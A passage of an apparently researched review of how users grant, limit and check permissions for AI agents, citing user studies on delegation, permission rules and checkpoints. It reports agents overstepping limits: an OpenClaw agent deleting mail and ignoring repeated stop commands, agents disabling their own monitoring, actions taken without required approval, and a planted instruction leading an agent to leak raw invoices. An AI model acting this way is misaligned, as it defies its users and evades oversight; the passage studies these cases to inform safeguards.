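| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
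| Check which file is ready to submit | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email drew the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, although the researchers considered the file check more serious. All 20 students mentioned in their comments that this version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them, and 18 said they had wanted a preview.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for the students' reaction, in which a person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student thought it was risky to let the agent send an email unchecked but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Regret also appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file nobody had asked for.

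Users can feel delegation regret even when an agent does only what they asked. In the email task, which was to draft and send a message, one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The student had authorized the email before knowing what it would say, and there was no checkpoint between writing and sending. Saving the schedule file was closer to overreach, because it was never part of the request.

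The lack of permission may not have been the students' only objection to the email. Its success rating was 3.70, more than half a point below that of any other task, so some students may have trusted the agent less simply because they thought the email was worse. The comments show that permission mattered a great deal, but not how much of the drop in trust it accounts for.

The file check is a poor test of whether irreversibility matters more than stakes. The researchers labelled it irreversible because handing in the wrong assignment could be final, but the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before handing it in. If the label is right, people wished for approval least on an irreversible task, which counts against the claim. If it is wrong, the email was the only irreversible task, and the study has no irreversible task with high stakes to compare it with.

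The internship comparison is a fairer contrast with the email because the researchers assigned both tasks moderate stakes. Students trusted the agent more with the comparison (3.95 against 3.10 for the email) and were much less keen for it to ask first (2.50 against 4.65). But the comparison ended in a recommendation they could ignore, while the email went out in their name. The two tasks therefore differ in whether the agent acted, whether another person would see the result, and whether anyone could take it back.

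Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these properties, and conclude only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction to the email. That is reasonable if "stakes" means the stakes of the whole task, not of what the agent itself did. Twenty students is a small sample, but the difference between the email and the file check was statistically significant for both trust and approval, so chance is not the main worry. A larger study with the same tasks still couldn't separate the properties. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the ratings.

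### A study of what people delegate

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking what they preferred. They had 73 students manage a website's posts, users and roles. Twenty-three had only the ordinary menus and forms, 25 could also use an AI assistant that carried out requests, and 25 were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Each student worked through 16 tasks that involved creating, reading, updating or deleting records.

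The researchers expected the 50 students with an assistant to use it less for riskier operations. They measured this by the average number of chat exchanges per task:

| Operation | Chat exchanges per task |
|---|---|
| Read | 0.391 |
| Delete | 0.386 |
| Create | 0.354 |
| Update | 0.250 |

Students used the assistant about as much for deleting as for reading, and the differences between operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between students were much larger, accounting for about half of the variation in chat use on the scale of the statistical model. Some students used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly at all, even among those told to rely on it.

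Dizon and colleagues have good reason to call the result for operations inconclusive. They measured delegation by counting messages, so a student who tells the assistant to delete a post in one message counts as delegating less than one who needs three messages to look something up. The count also misses other kinds of caution, such as checking that it is the right post before asking the assistant to delete it. With only 50 students, a modest difference between operations could easily have failed to reach significance.

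The finding about individual differences is more solid, but it doesn't explain why people differ. The researchers suggest that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines. They didn't measure trust, however, so the pattern could come from habit, typing speed or a preference for menus.

### Why the two studies differ

An obvious explanation is the difference between stated preferences and behaviour. Pochampally and colleagues asked students whether the agent should have checked with them, while Dizon and colleagues counted what students did. Many people might express caution about deletion when doing so takes no effort, then delegate it because that is quicker and easier than doing it by hand.

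The use of a test system is a weaker explanation on its own, because both studies used one. Deleting a made-up post from a practice website harms nobody, but the students knew that the OpenClaw emails went to a test account too. The explanation is more plausible when combined with the difference in measures, because students rating an agent can imagine it writing to their real professor, while students choosing between a chat box and a delete button have no real loss to avoid.

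The studies also measured different decisions. Every student in the OpenClaw study used the agent for the email, including those who most wanted it to ask first, so all of them would have counted as delegating by Dizon and colleagues' measure. A person can be as willing to delegate deleting as reading, yet want a confirmation only before the deletion. Dizon and colleagues similarly recommend that designers build previews and confirmations into the agent, because users may not hold back dangerous tasks on their own.

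Finally, nothing in the website tasks reached another person. If people react mainly to others seeing what an agent does in their name, they should be concerned about an email but not about a deletion on a private test site, and the two studies found this pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a simulation, 7 of the 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed an unrequested public post, and 12 allowed an unrequested permanent deletion. This difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

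Testing this properly would take a factorial experiment, which varies each property independently, as Pochampally and colleagues recommend. Nobody appears to have published one that varies reversibility alone. A simple version could have an agent post the same short note either to a whole class or to the student's private notebook, with or without the option to delete it later. The researchers would record how much students want the agent to ask first and whether they let it post without asking. Students should be wary of a private note they can't delete if permanence matters in itself, and more wary of a class post, even one they can remove a minute later, if visibility is what matters.

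## Writing down what the agent may do

A user who has worked out which actions are too risky to leave to an agent can list them before the agent starts. The easiest way is to include the list in the request. Many products also have settings for standing rules. The user can also restrict what the agent is able to do by sharing only one folder, setting a spending limit or giving it a narrow credential, which is a password, key or token that allows only some of the actions possible in an account.

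| Method | Example for the Lisbon trip | What happens if the agent tries something else |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain language | "Don't book a hotel without asking me" | Nothing, unless the model follows the instruction |
| Allow, ask or never rule | Reading the calendar: allow. Sending mail: ask. Deleting mail: never | The software around the model shows a prompt or refuses |
| Limit on an account, folder or amount | A card with a limit of €250 | The bank declines the payment |
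| Narrow credential | A mail connection that can read but not send or delete | The mail service rejects the command |

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction works only if the model follows it, but an enforced limit still works if the model misreads the task or follows a planted instruction, because other software checks the action. A card capped at €250 limits the traveller's loss from either mistake to €250.

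However, software can enforce only what it can check. A bank can decline a payment of €300, but it can't tell whether a €210 ticket is for the right Monday. So most people will need both limits to cap the damage and instructions to cover what the limits can't express.

An agent may act against its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces from her posts, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway. Over three minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026),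 an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had worked in a test inbox for weeks. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent compresses what it has accumulated to make room. The compressed version left out her instruction. The test inbox was too small to cause this problem, so weeks of success there were little evidence of how the agent would handle the real one.

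A read-only mail connection would have prevented the deletions even after compaction. The agent could still have done everything Yue had asked for, since it only had to read the mail to suggest what to delete.

An agent can also retain an instruction but misread it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

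Users seem to like firm limits. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81.3 percent of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when its scope was clearly bounded, and 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access. Some products build in such limits. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate copy of a project's code but is blocked from changing the main version directly.

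### From a written rule to an enforced one

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. It examines how the user states a rule, how the system translates the rule into a form that software can apply, and how the system checks each action against it.

A rule can go wrong at any of these points. Suppose the traveller writes, "Only message people who will be at the meeting." A language model turns this into a list of addresses, and a simple program checks every outgoing message against the list. The program is reliable, but if the model has included the address of a company-wide mailing list, the program will allow a message to the whole company.

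Twelve of the 21 proposals use checks that don't depend on an AI's judgement. Twelve reduce the work of writing rules, for instance by accepting plain language or predicting what the user wants, and eleven express the rules in a formal language. No proposal fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Yan built a system that sits between the agent and its tools and enforces the user's rules, which are written in everyday language. A language model labels each tool by what it can do, such as spending money or deleting something, and a program then applies the rules to those labels. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches or the label is uncertain, the system prompts the user.

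To test the labels, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates may be lower in ordinary use. Even so, a rule against deleting protects the user only from tools the system recognizes as able to delete.

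Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | How it handled permissions | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | A setting for each action: always allow, needs approval or blocked | It created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | It asked for access to a folder, and again before deleting files | Old sessions kept these permissions, and the app had no way to withdraw them |
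| Codex | It asked by default, with optional automated review | Users could not turn the review on for some tools and off for others |
| ChatGPT, chat | It asked before every action that needed permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could set no permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, although the chat version needed permission |

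The email draft did little harm, since the user could delete it. More troubling, the agent did not always ask before taking an action marked "needs approval", so a user who relies on the setting can't know what else the agent will do without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July, so the product may have changed since.

### What people choose when they write their own rules

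Rules that people set calmly in advance should protect them better than decisions they make in the middle of a task. Yan tested this by having 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

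One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed each action and either let it run or sent it to the participant. The third group set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but none of those actions was overreach.

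| | Approved every action | Model review with prompts | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The people with their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants and blocked none itself, so the 53.9 percent reflects the participants' decisions.

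The rules did little because most left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 participants, there were 245 occasions for overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

They approved each of the seven actions more often than the people who had no rules. Among those who got a prompt, 74 percent let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 35 percent of the people who were asked to approve every action. The figures were 61 and 35 percent for $12 travel insurance, and 100 and 88 percent for a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

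If participants with rules had approved only 40.3 percent of the 199 actions, as the group without rules did, they would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach in total. Protection was therefore weak mainly because of how they answered the prompts. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who saw the prompts, since cautious people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But that can't explain the overall result, which also counts those automatic blocks. Yan's data do not show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

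Participants missed a clear chance to block overreach in the private information category. Both actions there were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40 to 54 percent. However, participants couldn't know this when they set the rule, and in the other categories "never" would also have blocked necessary actions. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass that nobody had requested, but also the ride to the airport. The "never" rules that participants did set blocked 11 necessary actions.

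The experiment was a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, and participants couldn't lose any money or mail. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the group with rules because it was small. The extra recruitment probably didn't create the result, because the gap between that group and the people who approved every action was even larger, at 25.0 points, among the first 94 participants.

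Yan was also the study's only author, and what counts as overreach is partly a matter of judgement. Calling the airport to confirm a flight is arguably part of getting someone there, and nearly everyone approved it. Without that action, the share of overreach blocked would be about 68 percent for people who approved everything and 45 percent for those with their own rules, so the ranking would be the same.

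### Predicting permissions from past choices

If people won't write firm rules, software might be able to infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of information the assistant might share with a tool, such as a passport number for a travel booking, participants chose to share it always, only this time, not this time or never.

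The researchers then built a system to predict these choices. They gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, some background such as age and attitude to privacy, and the likely choices of people with similar histories. Its predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. For the 25.9 percent of requests where it was most confident, they were right 94.4 percent of the time.

People had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69 percent of the time. The system scored slightly less, 66.9 percent, when it had no past decisions to work from. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7 percent, so it did learn something from people's past choices.

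The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues used only the answers "always" and "never", which were less than half of participants' choices. In the other cases, participants had asked to decide again next time, and the test didn't measure whether the system would recognize those cases and leave the decision to them.

It was also least reliable where a traveller would most need it. It was right only 59.1 percent of the time about payment details and 75.9 percent about travel itineraries. With payment details, it mostly erred by withholding what people were willing to share. Overall, though, it would have shared 15.2 percent of the information that people had refused to share.

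### Why a past approval says little

Accurately predicting what people will approve is useful only if they approve what they want, and often they don't. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6 percent of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue.

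Inattention makes an approval weaker evidence of what a user wants. Suppose half of users want an agent to take a certain kind of action, and those users approve 95 percent of requests for it. Attentive users who don't want it might approve only 10 percent, in which case one approval raises the probability that the user wants it from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent. If the users who don't want it approve 67 percent, as the people with their own rules did for overreach in Yan's experiment, one approval raises the probability to only 59 percent. Three approvals would raise it to 74 percent if each were a separate decision, but three approvals clicked out of habit are little more evidence than one.

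Even attentive people can approve something because they misunderstood it. In Wu and colleagues' study, when the assistant requested information it did not need but participants thought it did, they shared the information 78.2 percent of the time. A system that learns from those approvals will keep sharing information that people disclosed by mistake.

An approval also applies to only one set of circumstances. Someone who accepts a fare of €235 for an important meeting has not agreed to pay €235 for every flight. Michael and Roesner criticize two proposals that update a user's permissions based on individual answers without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a user who refuses to let an agent delete a file may want to keep that file or may not want the agent to delete anything.

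People's advance answers don't reliably predict what they will approve either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle examples of such actions. Participants with their own rules later got 56 prompts in total about overreach actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details or not been paying attention.

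Letting software suggest a rule is safer than letting it adopt one. Yan proposes that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the system could suggest allowing all messages to that person, while still asking about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the rule, and a mistake would affect messages to only one recipient.

### Rules for the Lisbon trip

The traveller could divide each rule for the trip into a part that software can enforce and a part that remains an instruction. This assumes that the traveller's mail service and bank offer the necessary controls, which not all mail services and banks do.

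| Action | Rule | Enforced by software | Left as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and calendar | Allow | Read-only connections to both | Open only messages about the Lisbon meeting |
| Compare flights | Allow | No limit needed | Arrive before the meeting on Tuesday at ten |
| Buy a ticket | Allow one, up to €250 | A card that works once and declines anything above €250 | Choose a refundable fare and check the date |
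| Book a hotel or extras | Ask | A second payment on the same card fails | Suggest a hotel and give the price |
| Tell Marta the arrival time | Allow | A sending tool that accepts only Marta's address | Mention nothing except the arrival time |
| Write to anyone else | Never | The same sending tool | None |
| Delete mail or calendar entries | Never | The read-only connections | None |

The traveller still depends on the model to follow the instructions in the right-hand column. If compaction removed all of them, the agent could buy a bad ticket for up to €250 or send Marta something embarrassing, but it couldn't book a hotel, write to the traveller's employer or empty the mailbox. The connections should also expire when the trip ends, so that the traveller doesn't have to remember to revoke them.

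A rule such as "Allow spending on travel" would be too broad for a traveller who wanted only a way to get to a meeting. Besides the ticket, the agent could buy a hotel room, a seat upgrade, insurance and a lounge pass without breaking the rule.

The rule "Allow a payment of €210 for the Monday evening flight" would be too narrow. When the fare rises to €235, the rule no longer applies and the agent has to ask, even though the traveller would gladly have paid the difference. If most rules are this specific, the traveller will end up approving actions one at a time, much as Yan's participants did after choosing "ask".

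## Choosing when the agent should stop and ask

A rule requiring the agent to ask leaves the decision to the person, but each question takes some of their time. Asking too rarely leads to mistakes that a short question would have prevented, while asking too often can take the person as much time as doing the task themselves.

### The expected cost of one action

Asking about an action is worthwhile when

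p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, d is the chance that the person notices this when asked, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of the person's time.

Suppose an agent is about to tidy a folder, and there is a 0.002 chance that it will move files the person needs where they are. Putting them back would take an hour (3,600 seconds), while answering a prompt takes 5 seconds. If the person always notices a bad request, each prompt saves an average of 0.002 × 1 × 3,600 = 7.2 seconds, so it is worth showing. If they notice only 13.6 percent of bad requests, a rate discussed in the next section, the prompt saves about 1 second but still takes 5 to answer. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that whether a prompt is worth showing can depend on how attentive the person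 is.

For a reversible action, L is the cost of the repair. If nobody can undo the action, L is the whole loss, which may be far larger. In this example, asking even the inattentive person is worthwhile once L exceeds 5 ÷ (0.002 × 0.136), or about five hours of their time. But that person would still let 86 percent of bad requests through. When a loss would be severe and permanent, taking the tool away from the agent is safer than relying on an approval prompt.

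Expected utility was used to decide when to ask the user long before current agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected utility.

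Suppose scheduling an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user wants nothing and 0.2 if they want an appointment. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because the question is a small nuisance. If P is the probability that the user wants an appointment, scheduling one is worth P on average, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8P, and asking is worth 0.8. The program should therefore do nothing when P is below 25 percent, schedule the appointment when P is above 80 percent, and ask in between. If an unwanted appointment were much worse, say −3 instead of 0, the program should schedule one without asking only when P is above 95 percent.

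Horvitz let these values change with the situation, since an unwanted window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work. LookOut also gave users time to read a message before offering help. If they ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it and did nothing. An agent that is about to make a payment or delete something should also treat silence as a refusal.

### How long a careful answer takes

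Five seconds is too low an estimate for a request that needs any thought. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55 percent of the bad requests. Others saw the user's original instruction, the relevant earlier steps and a sentence describing their combined effect. They took a median of 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2 percent.

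In the formula, the fuller prompt raises d from about 0.45 to 0.76 and adds about 17 seconds to c. The extra time is worthwhile only if p × L is more than about 55 seconds. If a mistake takes an hour to repair, the chance that the action is unwanted must be at least 1.5 percent. Even the conventional prompt is worth showing only if that chance is at least about 1 percent. By this measure, neither prompt would be worth showing in the folder example.

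These figures probably don't carry over exactly to ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are bad and people have less reason to be alert. The formula also leaves out wrong refusals. People refused 8 percent of the legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 14 percent with the fuller one. If nearly all of an agent's requests are legitimate, the delays from wrong refusals could outweigh the prompts' benefits.

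### Questions about what the person wants

Many questions are about a choice the person never specified, so a yes or no would not settle them. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule that the agent should ask only if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that the traveller would rather fly on Monday evening than on Tuesday morning. If the wrong flight would be €50 worse for them, guessing costs 0.3 × 50 = €15 on average, which an answer would save. If the difference were only €2, an answer would save 60 cents, and the agent should choose Monday without asking. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so it also has to consider how much a wrong choice would matter.

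Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates how much it would gain from a question before asking it. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It asked less when users could easily correct its answers afterwards, because a correction gave it much the same information as an answer to a question would have. The users in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how much real people mind being asked.

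An answer can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with one piece of information missing and supplied it at different points in the run. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40 percent of the time, counting a success if any of three attempts worked. Success rose to 78 percent when agents learned the detail after 10 percent of the expected number of actions, but only to 50 percent when they learned it after 30 percent. After 70 percent, the detail no longer helped. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the run.

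The pattern did not hold everywhere. In code repair, agents that learned the goal after 90 percent of the expected actions still succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without that information. In a set of simulated office tasks, when agents learned the goal had no reliable effect. Still, asking about the goal early has little downside. The traveller's agent should find out whether an evening flight is acceptable before it compares fares, but it can ask later which card to use.

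The models that Gulati and colleagues tested didn't ask early enough. Each model ran 100 sessions of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of them, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

Sometimes an agent can look for the answer instead of asking. Suppose there is an even chance that the traveller's old emails reveal a preference for evening flights, and that each search has a 60 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the preference is less likely to be there, so a second search has only a 17 percent chance and a third 8 percent. After a failure or two, it is usually better to ask.

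*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends this calculation to a person who supervises several agents. Each question delays the answers to the others, so an agent that could find the answer itself may hold up one that can't. But an agent with other work can gain by asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In 864 simulated cases, a method that took these delays into account cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three simpler rules. The method needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed, which few users could supply.

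### Placing checkpoints in a longer task

Checking every step of a long task catches mistakes immediately but takes a lot of time, while a person who checks only at the end may have to search the whole record for a mistake and have the agent redo most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the checkpoints that take the least time overall.

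The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. When something went wrong, people usually checked whether the result was right, diagnosed which step had failed, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. The model adds up the expected time for this routine.

Let V(i) be the expected time still needed once the person has verified every step up to step i. If the next checkpoint comes after step j, the expected time is

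T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose steps i + 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

The sum runs over every step m where the first error could have occurred. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all choices of j. No work remains after the final check, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. By the time it reaches the beginning, it has found the best next checkpoint from every point in the task.

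Take a task with two steps, each of which succeeds 70 percent of the time. Confirming a result, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and correction time is left out because every error needs correcting sooner or later. With only the last step left,

V(1) = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + V(1)),

which gives about 2.29 units. V(1) appears on both sides because the repeated step may fail again. Someone who checks after each step goes through this twice, for a total of 4.57.

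For someone who checks only at the end, the total is

V(0) = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 2.29),

or 4.30 units. There is a 0.3 chance that the first step fails, in which case the person diagnoses one step and the agent redoes both. There is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 chance that only the second step fails, in which case the person has to look through two steps but the agent redoes just one.

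| Success rate per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 70% | 4.57 | 4.30 |
| 90% | 2.67 | 1.88 |

Frequent checks are more useful when the agent is less reliable. Zhou and colleagues found this in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. At success rates of 70 percent or less per step, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. At 99 percent, it had only the final check. When a few steps were much more likely to fail than the rest, the checkpoints clustered around them.

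### Testing the checkpoints on people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a final check. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

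The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. People also answered each confirmation 38 percent faster, since they had fewer steps to think about.

Every task in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers used to place the checkpoints, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs extra checks only add time. The experiment had no group that checked every step, so it shows only that the checkpoints beat a single check at the end. The agent was working for 78 percent of the measured time, and someone who would use that time for other things might prefer a longer task with fewer interruptions.

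The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that a check always reveals an error. An inattentive person would miss some errors, so a checkpoint would be less useful than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step, losing only time, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions such as sending an email, which have to be checked beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

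### Whether people notice a bad plan

The agent can also write a plan and ask for approval before it starts. The person then only has to decide once for the whole task, and changing a plan takes less work than undoing actions. But the person has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use now, on six simulated tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying off a credit card. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to use it unchanged. In each group, some participants approved or changed every step as the agent worked, while others let it run alone. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

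Participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted 87 percent of the good ones and the same share of the flawed ones. In one task, the person wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, although the tutorial had said the agent could perform only one action per step. More than four in five participants trusted this plan, and it failed every time the agent followed it unchanged. He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were well organized and mentioned most of what the task required.

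Some of this trust was more reasonable than it seems. He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, but with the flawed credit card plan, the agent still reached the right result in 78 percent of runs without human involvement. An agent can correctly fill a gap in a plan while carrying it out.

Editing improved some bad plans but made good ones worse. It raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent when the agent then ran alone. The table gives the share of correct results across all six tasks.

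| | Agent ran alone | Participant checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Participant could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helps more consistently than involving them in the plan, but the evidence is limited. Checking steps clearly improved results in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the plan unchanged, the success rate was 6 percent when the agent ran alone and 23 percent when people checked each step, so most people still missed the problem.

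### Approving a plan or approving steps

The Japan task shows why approving a plan isn't enough. Even with a high-quality plan, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A plan to "book a flight on Monday evening" may not reveal that the agent has the wrong Monday. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) also cites a study of nearly 17,000 runs in which coding agents frequently departed from the plans they were given.

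People who approve plans often don't read them closely. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line. This can be sensible, because someone who intends to inspect the result has less need to study the plan, provided the agent does nothing irreversible before then.

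A better layout can help people review a plan more thoroughly. Felder and colleagues built a system that lists the plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts and add tests that the finished code must pass. Sixteen developers tried it alongside the standard planning modes in Claude Code and Codex. With the new system, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to test it, and they felt more in control. They also took longer, so the choice again depends on whether the possible loss justifies the extra time.

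Approving individual steps has a different weakness, which is that steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this step has no reason to refuse. Approving the plan would not have helped either, because the agent read the planted instruction after it had started. To judge the request, the user needs to see the original restriction and where the file's contents came from.

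Users can therefore best catch a misunderstanding about the goal when they review a plan, and a wrong amount, date or recipient when they review a step. For the Lisbon trip, the traveller could approve a short plan stating which evening the agent will book and whether the booking includes a hotel. The checkpoint before payment could then show the chosen flight next to the meeting date from the invitation. Prompts for each search in between would add little. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies a similar combination in an interface called Magentic-UI, where the user first reviews a plan and can then open a description and screenshot of each action.

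### Asking and interrupting

A person can also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, rather than wait for it to ask. This can catch errors that the agent would never ask about. For example, if the agent has misread the date in the invitation, it may be quite sure that it has the right Monday. Setting a model to reason more may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models then tended to ask for fewer clarifications.

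But interruption works only while somebody is watching. Watching a 20-minute run takes 1,200 seconds of attention, while three checkpoints at 33 seconds each take about 100. Six of the eight people in the first study by Zhou and colleagues said they were still unsure when to check on the agent, even though they could take over from it. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

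Planned checkpoints avoid both problems because they don't depend on the agent's uncertainty or the person's constant attention. The person still needs a way to interrupt the agent between checkpoints, quickly and from anywhere. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools directly, because an agent may keep going after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did.

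## Approving requests one by one, and why attention fails

Checkpoints and rules that require an agent to ask for approval protect people only if they read each request and judge it correctly. Coding agents can send many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command by default.

### What the person has to judge

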